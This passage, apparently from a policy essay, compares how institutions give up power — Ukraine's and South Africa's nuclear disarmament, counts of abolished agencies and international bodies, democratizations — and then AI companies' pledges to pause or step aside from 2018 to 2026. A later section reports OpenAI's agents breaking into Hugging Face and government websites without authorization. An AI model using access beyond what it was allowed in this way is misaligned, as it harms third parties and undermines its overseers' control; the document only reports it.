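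South Africa is the clearest example of a government destroying working nuclear weapons that it had built itself. It acted after the threat that had justified the weapons was gone, and it had no nuclear-armed rival to take advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union were in the opposite position when they discussed the Baruch Plan. South Africa destroyed its bomb designs but kept the uranium and the scientists.

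### What Ukraine could do with its warheads

At the end of 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world, including about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), several specialists discuss a history by Mariana Budjeryn, and she replies. They agree that Ukraine could not have launched the long-range missiles, because the system that authorized a launch was in Moscow.

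Ukraine could probably have prevented a launch. President Kravchuk shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk also asked engineers for a button that would physically block a launch, but they could not build one, so his veto depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty.

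Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads, including those in the central storage sites. Budjeryn originally wrote that Moscow controlled those sites, but corrected this after Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, challenged it. Ukraine's factories had also built many of the missiles. But the country had no plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium for new warheads, and it couldn't afford to build them during a severe economic crisis. Given time, Ukraine's engineers might have gained control of some weapons, but they would have struggled to maintain and replace them.

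The smaller, short-range weapons may have been easier to use. Most accounts say they had electronic locks, but a Russian general later wrote that his country had not finished installing such locks even on its own weapons until 1993. Russia hurried to remove these weapons. Kravchuk suspended the transfers in February 1992, but his defense ministry, where Russia still had great influence, resumed them without the consent of Ukraine's civilian leaders. The last of the weapons were gone by May.

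### The price of giving them up

Ukraine's parliament promised in 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. The 1986 disaster at the Chornobyl nuclear plant had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and a promise to disarm also made it easier to leave the Soviet Union. Russia's claims to Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet then made some members of parliament more cautious about disarming. In November 1993, parliament approved an arms treaty but attached so many conditions that the United States and Russia refused to accept the vote.

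Pifer recalls that the negotiators had to settle four questions: Ukraine's security, the value of the uranium, the cost of dismantling the missiles, and where to dismantle them. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on answers. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, which would destroy them and send back fuel for Ukraine's power stations. The United States would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers.

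Russia, the United States and Britain responded to Ukraine's security concerns in the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders" and not to threaten or use force against it (quoted in Giacomo 2022, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*). American officials insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want an obligation to defend Ukraine. The signatories agreed to consult each other if questions arose about these promises, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia had a veto there.

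The last warheads left for Russia by June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

### Was it a mistake?

Many people now treat Ukraine as proof that a country should never give up nuclear weapons. *Ukraine Once Held 1900 Nuclear Warheads* (2025), published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, marked the anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum as the day "guarantees failed". Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum as US president, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to disarm. Robin Möser, a historian who contributed to the discussion of Budjeryn's book, calls the memorandum "profoundly useless".

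Pifer and Budjeryn argue that keeping the weapons would have changed the rest of Ukraine's history too. Ukraine would have lost Western aid and loans while its economy was shrinking, and Russia would not have helped it maintain the warheads. The loudest supporter of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States than Russia. But Pifer accepts that Ukraine might have decided differently if its leaders had seriously expected a Russian invasion. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear members of parliament, believed that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer.

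Polina Sinovets, another contributor, argues that Russia's nuclear weapons helped it to attack Ukraine, because fear of escalation kept American troops out. In her view, the war gives other countries a reason to want nuclear weapons, even if the weapons Ukraine gave up could never have protected it.

Ukraine gave up an arsenal that it could not fully control, so its case is weaker evidence than South Africa's about surrendering a working weapon, but better evidence about what can go wrong with the terms. Ukraine handed over the last warheads about two and a half years after the January 1994 agreement and could not get them back. It received the reactor fuel and the money for dismantling missiles over a similar period or soon after, and could have slowed its deliveries of warheads if the fuel and money had not come. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold indefinitely, and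 once the warheads were gone Ukraine had little left to withhold. Budjeryn regards the promise as legally binding (Pankieiev, *Interview with Mariana Budjeryn*), but the memorandum set no penalty for breaking it.

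## What the counts show about how public bodies end and why rulers yield

The cases so far cannot show how often institutions give up power. Since 1976 political scientists have counted the endings of American agencies and international organizations, and the times authoritarian governments gave way to democracy. They found that endings are common, but they learned much less about consent because none of them measured how often an institution chose to end against its own interest.

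### Two counts of American agencies

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study covered 175 agencies that existed in US federal executive departments in 1923. By 1973, only 27, about 15 percent, had ended. Lewis got a very different result by following agencies from their creation. He used an official directory, the *United States Government Manual*, to list 426 agencies that the federal government set up between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended.

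Lewis's abstract puts this at 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His article also says that 38 percent of the agencies were still open when his data ended, which matches the 62 percent, so he may have calculated it from a slightly different total. His argument does not depend on which figure is right.

Much of the gap between 15 and 59 percent comes from differences between the two samples. Kaufman's agencies already existed in 1923, so many were past the early years, when agencies are most at risk, and his method missed later agencies that were short-lived. He also left out independent agencies, such as regulatory commissions, which may be easier to close than a bureau inside a cabinet department. Both lists miss some agencies, such as the War Production Board, which directed American industry from 1942 to 1945,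 too late for Kaufman's list and too early for Lewis's.

Lewis found a higher rate even though his agencies had less time to fail. Each of Kaufman's had fifty years, while an agency in Lewis's study that opened in 1990 had only seven. The higher rate does not prove that modern agencies are more fragile than old ones. Lewis suspects that people think early agencies were durable because they remember the survivors and forget those that ended, such as the Grain Futures Administration.

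Some of the 251 endings he counted were only reorganizations. He did not count an agency that only changed its name or moved intact to another department, but he did count one whose name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on with some of the same work. The Council on Economic Policy opened in 1973 and became part of an Economic Policy Board a year later.

### Agencies close when their opponents win

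Lewis also examined what made closure more likely by estimating each agency's hazard rate, the chance that it closes in a given year if it has lasted that long. The rate was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency opened. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House, because an agency's supporters then had no branch of government from which to defend it. A new House majority made little difference by itself, but the rate more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both.

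Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to close as those that a president or department set up. Wars multiplied the risk of closure by about two and a half, as presidents rearranged the government to fight them.

The economist Anthony Downs argued that a bureau becomes less likely to be abolished as it ages, since it has more time to build support among the people it serves. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposed a different model and tested it on Lewis's data. In this model, politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or loyal. They learn mainly from rare failures, such as the savings and loan crisis that led Congress to abolish the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, they wait for more evidence before acting. The model therefore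 predicts that the risk of abolition starts low, rises as failures occur and later falls. In the data, the risk peaked about five years after an agency opened.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government's deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money at first, even though politicians nearly always justify it as a way to save money. The government may have to pay severance, relocate staff and approve other spending to win over the agency's supporters in Congress. The refund to Darien shareholders and the Japanese lords' stipends were exit terms of the same general kind. If Carpenter and Lewis are right, a government is least able to buy out an incumbent when it is short of money, which is also when it talks most about cutting.

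These studies mostly treat the closing of an agency as something done by outsiders. The data record who was president when the agency ended but not what its leaders wanted. They would not distinguish a chairman who argued for abolition, as Alfred Kahn came close to doing at the Civil Aeronautics Board, from one who opposed it until the end.

### How international organizations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ended. She included only organizations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. She excluded bodies created by existing organizations, which other researchers have found to end at a higher rate, so a broader list would probably have shown a higher percentage.

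| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Succession by a new and different body | 61 |
| Dissolution | 58 |
| Desuetude | 48 |
| Merger with, or absorption by, another organization | 40 |
| Expiry of the founding treaty | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

(The categories add up to 217, one short of her total.)

In nearly three-quarters of the cases, governments decided to dissolve, replace or merge the organization. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that institutions can agree to end, because the governments were deciding about a body they controlled and kept their own power, as the League's members did in 1946. In 101 of the cases another organization took over, so many of the governments continued to cooperate on the same subject through that organization.

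The European Coal and Steel Community was one of only four organizations to end because its treaty expired. This low count is not evidence that sunset clauses fail, because most international organizations never had a closing date, and the figures do not show how many of the rest reached theirs and were extended.

Of the 218 organizations that ended, 47 did so within ten years of their founding and about half within twenty. Their average age at the end was 23 years, but this covers only organizations that had ended, so it is not a life expectancy. Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

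The timing of these endings is another reason to doubt that most were free choices. Only one organization ended in the first decade of the twentieth century, but eight, or 19 percent of those then in existence, ended in the next, which included the First World War. Security organizations ended more often than others, usually during upheaval and without a replacement. Technical and scientific ones ended less often, and frequently in peacetime, with a new body ready to do similar work. Governments seem to find it easiest to close an organization calmly when they lose nothing they still want.

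### Large organizations are harder to close

In these totals, the League of Nations counts the same as the International Wool Study Group. Dijkstra and Debre separated large organizations from small ones in a list of 534 founded since 1815. They called an organization "major" if it had half of the world's states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff.

| Type of organization | Total | Ended | Share |
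|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all states as members | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Strong powers | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| At least 50 staff | 126 | 6 | 5% |
| At least 300 staff | 49 | 1 | 2% |
| Major (passed at least one of the three tests) | 153 | 16 | 10% |
| Passed all three tests | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Minor (passed none) | 381 | 124 | 33% |

Their overall rate was 26 percent, below Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39, mainly because they did not count an organization as dead if another had replaced or absorbed it. They checked the doubtful cases by hand and added five, including the League and the International Refugee Organization, which brought the number of dead major organizations to 21, or about 14 percent.

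Such lists include some doubtful cases. One of the 21, a commission that protects the Moselle river from pollution, still had a working office in Germany. The Arab Maghreb Union is on the list because its members' main assembly had not met since 2007, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites it as an organization that became active again in 2012.

Dijkstra and Debre think the usual obstacles to closing an organization, which are the cost of replacing it and resistance from its staff, grow with its size. They also think a large organization has courts and expertise that are useful for new tasks. They were writing about why some large organizations closed anyway, so they did not test these explanations against one another.

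Long survival may also be a cause of large membership and not only a result of it, because an organization that lasts longer has more time to recruit half of the world's states. This is less of a problem for staff numbers, since few organizations that start with fewer than 50 employees ever grow past that number. The result for staff is also the strongest in the table.

The survival of all eleven of the largest organizations is only weak evidence that they are safer than other major ones. If each had the same 10 percent chance of ending as major organizations in general, there would still be about a 31 percent chance that all eleven survived. The gap between 10 and 33 percent is based on far more cases. If resistance by officials explains part of that gap, the organizations with the most say over their own future have mostly used that influence to keep going.

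### Rulers who lost control

Authoritarian rulers are closer than agencies to an incumbent who decides his own fate. Treisman looked at every democratization between 1800 and 2015. Researchers disagree about what counts as one, so he used eight definitions and found 316 episodes. He dropped 46 in which he could find no real reform. HeSummarized each of the other 270, using more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources, and judged which explanations fit.

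He began with five theories in which rulers share or surrender power on purpose. The ranges below come from his eight definitions.

| Why the ruler would choose to yield | Share of cases that fit |
|---|---|
| To settle a long conflict that neither side can win | 12–24% |
| To prevent a revolution by making a promise of redistribution believable | 4–6% |
| To win new voters against a rival within the elite | 3–8% |
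| To persuade citizens to fight in a war | Up to 8% |
| To push governments away from patronage | 1–2% |
| At least one of these reasons | 22–39% |

Mistakes were much more common. Treisman calls an action a mistake if a feasible alternative would have served the ruler better given the real odds, whether or not the ruler knew them. At least one mistake probably contributed in 67 to 85 percent of cases. Augusto Pinochet of Chile called a referendum that he was sure he would win, and lost it. His team had decided to make fraud impossible so that nobody could question the victory. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought Britain would not fight. The most frequent mistake was alienating the army. Other rulers made concessions that they could not control, as Mikhail Gorbachev did with his reforms.

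The two sets of figures overlap because a ruler can make a mistake first and bargain afterward. Pinochet, for example, negotiated protections for the armed forces in the years after his defeat. Only 6 to 15 percent of democratizations fit one of the five theories and involved no mistake. Adding cases where rulers made no clear mistake but yielded for reasons outside the five theories, such as foreign pressure or occupation, brings the share of deliberate democratizations to between 14 and 31 percent.

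### Conceding under threat

The best-known theory of deliberate concession is in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). It starts from a conflict between a rich elite and a poor majority that would like to take the elite's wealth but can rarely organize a revolt. When a shock such as an economic crisis makes a revolt possible, the elite can use force or offer to share some of its income.

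The elite can withdraw the offer once the crowds have gone home, and everyone knows this. Giving the poor the vote makes the commitment credible, because they will still have a say over taxes when they can no longer threaten a revolution. The elite accepts democracy when it expects to lose less through taxes than through repression or revolution. A weaker opposition can sometimes win a larger concession. If the poor can organize only once in a generation, a promise is worth almost nothing to them, so they have reason to insist on a permanent change.

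Part of this theory fits the historical record. Treisman found mass unrest before 75 to 84 percent of democratizations, and other researchers have found that governments extended the vote more often after unrest. But the theory also implies that protesters wanted redistribution, that reform gave it to them, and that they then stopped protesting. Only 4 to 6 percent of cases fit the whole theory, and Treisman considers South Africa in 1994 the only very clear example. In Armenia in 1998, the unrest was about Nagorno-Karabakh rather than wealth. Poland's communist leaders hoped that sharing power in 1989 would help them raise prices, which is nearly the opposite of buying off the poor.

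Acemoglu and Robinson disagree more deeply with Treisman about how well rulers understand their position. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite sees the danger and gives way in time. In up to 49 percent of Treisman's cases, somebody removed the ruler first, and the people who took over introduced democracy. In 1848 Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to give the vote to another fifty or a hundred thousand men. The king refused because he thought he would lose his majority, and a revolution overthrew him.

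Treisman's test is demanding, though. An elite could give people the vote out of fear and later find ways to avoid paying for it. He would count such a case against the theory, and he would be right about the claim that voting rights make a promise reliable. But the case would still support the simpler idea that threats can produce concessions.

### Conceding from strength

Slater and Wong (2013) argue in *The Strength to Concede* that a ruling party may also give up its monopoly on power because it is strong. Unlike a military government, which has to leave office to restore democracy, a party only has to hold free elections, which it may win.

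In an earlier essay, Slater and Wong (2012) gave three conditions. The party must be strong enough to expect victory, usually because it has run an effective state during years of economic growth. It must have had a clear warning that it is past its peak, such as a bad election, a financial crisis, mass protests or pressure from a foreign patron. And its leaders must decide that reform is the best way to keep power. They call this moment the "bittersweet spot". A party at its peak sees no reason to change, while one that has waited too long can expect to lose and perhaps face revenge.

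Their main examples are Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, lifted martial law in 1987 and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. Indonesia's Golkar was closely tied to the fallen dictator Suharto, but it was part of every coalition government from 1999 to the time they were writing. According to a review of their later book in Inside Story, the elites in these countries did not think they faced revolution or collapse. In that respect, their argument contradicts Acemoglu and Robinson's.

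These parties also gave up less power than it might seem. Slater and Wong note that a party may expect a large majority partly because it drew the electoral districts while it still ruled as a dictatorship.

Treisman can accept all of this in principle, since he does not call it a mistake when a ruler democratizes expecting to stay dominant. But he reads the same three countries differently. He lists South Korea among the probable examples of concession under threat. For Taiwan and Indonesia, he stresses the ruling group's error in picking leaders who turned out to be reformers. Furious Kuomintang veterans later expelled one of them, Lee Teng-hui, from the party.

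Much of this disagreement is about whose interests count. Slater and Wong say only the top leaders need to benefit, and most party members may not. Treisman also looks at the members who trusted those leaders and lost out as a result. Both descriptions could be true of the same event, because a party can do well after reform while many of the people who used to run it do badly.

The theory is harder to use in advance, because a leader can recognize the right moment only by guessing how fast the party will decline. In 2012 Slater and Wong thought that Singapore's ruling party was ideally placed to democratize after mild losses the year before, but it has kept winning elections under much the same system. They also thought that Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance in 1998, and it lost power in 2018.

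Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) summarizes an argument by the political scientist Michael Miller that fits both kinds of concession. Miller thinks democratization is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible, either because the rulers are already weak or because they expect to remain strong. France in 1950 resembled the weak rulers, since it was about to lose its hold on German steel anyway. The Spanish conservatives who voted for reform in 1976 were closer to the strong rulers because they expected to win the next election. On this view, the rulers least likely to yield are those who are secure now but would lose everything after democratization.

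### What Treisman's cases cannot show

Treisman studied only countries that democratized. Rulers who survived may have made just as many mistakes, and if so, mistakes do not explain why the others fell. To find out, someone would have to search the history of lasting dictatorships as thoroughly. He recognizes this and makes no general causal claim. His tests of the deliberate-choice theories have the same gap.

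Hindsight is another difficulty, because a dictator makes thousands of decisions and a historian who knows how the story ended will usually find a bad one. Treisman partly guarded against this by leaving doubtful cases out of his main figures. In half of the episodes he found at least two mistakes, so his verdict on those does not depend on a single judgment. A research assistant who separately coded 14 episodes found mistakes in the same 12 as Treisman. But the assistant used the same sources and the same list of possible mistakes, so the agreement shows that the method is consistent but not that it is correct.

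### The missing count

The rulers whom Treisman classes as choosing democracy were not necessarily acting against their own interests, since all five theories assume that the ruler expects to do better by yielding than by resisting. A ruler who gave up a secure position on principle would be hard to find in his figures, because he groups those who yielded for other reasons with those who gave way to foreign pressure.

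Measuring that kind of choice would require a different list, made up of bodies that faced a serious proposal to end. It would record whether they could have carried on, what their members stood to lose and how they voted. It would have to include bodies that refused, such as the Soviet congress whose deputies declined to dissolve it in 1991. No such list exists. The chance that an incumbent will step aside is probably much lower than the death rates of agencies and international organizations, because other people decided to end most of those bodies.

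## AI companies' promises to stop, share or step aside, 2018 to 2026

Unlike most incumbents in the earlier cases, two frontier AI companies said in advance when they would give up power. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had left its promise out of a new set of principles, and Anthropic had replaced its own with a narrower one.

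### OpenAI promises to help a rival

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, published its charter in April 2018. In it, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

The charter gives only an example of what would trigger the promise, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It names no one to estimate that chance or to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious. In practice OpenAI would judge both, and it could avoid keeping the promise by disputing either.

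OpenAI risked little by making the promise in 2018, because it had no large business to lose. The promise also suited its mission, which the charter counts as fulfilled if OpenAI helps someone else build safe AGI. But the charter also says OpenAI has to be at the leading edge of AI to have any influence. OpenAI was therefore supposed to compete as hard as it could, then stop when it was about to lose.

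OpenAI still cited the promise five years later. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, lists the promise and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

### The board approaches Anthropic

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Reuters and other news organizations reported at the time that, over the next few days, the directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, turned down both ideas.

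More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He was back in charge within five days.

The approach to Anthropic is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival. It was not made under the charter's promise, since no one suggested that Anthropic was about to build AGI, but it suggests how hard that promise would be to keep. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave and take much of the company's value with them, a power the League of Nations' officials did not have over their employers in 1946. Many of OpenAI's staff also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

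### Microsoft's rights and the arrival of AGI

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft included another kind of surrender, in which Microsoft would give up rights. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. Once AGI arrived, Microsoft's rights to anything newer would end. This was in effect a sunset clause tied to an event instead of a date. The two companies then had to agree on how to recognize that AGI had arrived.

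Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows their attempts:

- The only public definition in 2019 was the charter's, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is too vague to settle a dispute over a license.
- A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
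- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
- In April 2026 they set fixed dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

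Willison takes that last phrase to mean that the clause is dead. OpenAI (2026) presented the new deal as a source of "long-term clarity".

OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible, so neither could trust the other to judge. Fixed dates avoid this problem because nobody has to judge whether they have passed. Microsoft's contract also gave it the right to press for a clearer test, and the billions of dollars it had at stake gave it a motive. Nobody outside OpenAI had similar leverage over the charter, and its wording never became more precise.

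### A new structure and new principles

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft supported the change, according to OpenAI (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted it on several conditions, including that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stay in control. The company removed its cap on investors' returns, which was one of the two safeguards it had cited in 2023.

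The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Only two of the foundation's 11 board members do not also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a member. The other is Zico Kolter, who chairs a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. The committee's power is more definite than anything in the charter, and two state governments have an interest in preserving it, but it covers releases and not helping a competitor.

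Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued to hold it to its original purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a federal jury sided with Sam Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

In *Our principles*, published on April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) lists five principles to guide OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to step aside is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would be a joint pause, in which OpenAI kept its own program. Altman also promises to be transparent about when and why the principles change, but he does not mention the old promise or explain why he left it out.

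Euronews (2026) may have overstated the case in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI never announced that it had withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website, unchanged, in June 2026. That same month, though, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that its work was "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's. The promise seems to be falling out of use without any decision that anyone could challenge.

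### Anthropic promises to pause, and withdraws the promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI also interprets the early versions as a commitment to pause.

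The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it did this at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer requires it to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

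1. The capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
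3. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to provide. A RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. This is a fair point in its favor, because an open retreat is easier to criticize than a promise that a company has made meaningless without saying so. Anthropic also explained its retreat at length.

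But the promise was meant for the situation described in the third reason. If no company could build adequate safeguards, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop. The company dropped that obligation before it reached the levels where stopping was most likely to be necessary. One executive told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to make him want to get free.

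Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good.

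These promises are closer to Krasner's contracts than the old one was, because what Anthropic gives up depends on what others do. They also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to limit the influence of commercial pressure on its decisions. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, they choose some of its directors and were eventually to choose a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

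The trust has less say over the scaling policy. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust could object to the February rewrite but not veto it. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026). They can learn more about a danger this way, but they would still have to act through the directors to stop the company.

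Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic publishes these plans separately from its scaling policy, which it still describes as voluntary.

### The government withdraws two models

The US government imposed the largest interruption to Anthropic's business in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. An executive order that month had called for only a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

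The episode fits Forethought's view that a state can step in whenever a company becomes too important. Anthropic had spent more than two years writing rules for when it should hold back a model, and the government made it withdraw two models without relying on any of those rules. But the episode is poor evidence about whether a company would accept a lasting loss, because Anthropic got its models back in 19 days.

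### Pauses the companies chose

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. On August 18, the company announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

The partial pause lasted two weeks for the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would take about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models used. The pause was partly a response to OpenAI's written safety policy, because a coming model, Astra, might reach the policy's "critical" level of hacking ability, which triggers stricter rules.

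OpenAI had reason not to slow down. Its revenue for the three months to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed. Liu also reports that online commenters suspect a company could stop a training run because it was going badly and call that a safety pause, since outsiders can't tell the difference.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and again paused training of its most advanced models. It then held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That month Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

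Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company would delay the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that no particular security incident prompted the delay.

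Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have thought the delay would cost the company much.

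By making these pauses, the companies gave up time in a close race, which counts against the claim that no company will ever slow down alone. But this kind of step is the easiest for an incumbent to take, because each company decided when to stop and can decide when to start again. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy confirming that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Both companies have kept that freedom, but they have loosened or neglected their duty to pause.

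| Commitment or order | Trigger | Judge | Enforcement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to step aside, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Nobody named, so in practice OpenAI | None | Its own AGI program; never paid |
| Microsoft clause, 2019–2026 | AGI | OpenAI, with an expert panel from 2025 | A contract | Microsoft's rights to new technology; never paid |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | Models outgrow safeguards | Anthropic | Its board, which could change the policy | Better safeguards; an open-ended halt if they failed |
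| Anthropic's conditional delays, 2026 | A clear lead, or proof that rivals are safe | Anthropic | The same board | Delay, but only when rivals are behind or careful |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Security incidents and a capability threshold | OpenAI | None from outside | Weeks of training and a later release |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | A new frontier model | Anthropic | None; the company calls it an experiment | Two weeks' use of each model in AI research |
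| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | A government decision | The department | Export-control law | 19 days without two models |

The pledges that could have required companies to give up the most had the vaguest conditions, and no outsider had the role of judging whether those conditions had been met. The Microsoft clause was the only pledge that another party could have taken to court, and the two companies negotiated it away. Outsiders could not enforce most of the other pledges, just as they could not enforce the US government's 2000 deadline for ending its role in Internet naming.

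### Would stopping alone only help less careful rivals?

Anthropic's main argument for changing its policy is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the chance to study the most capable models and to influence laws. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

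Amodei repeated the argument in November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

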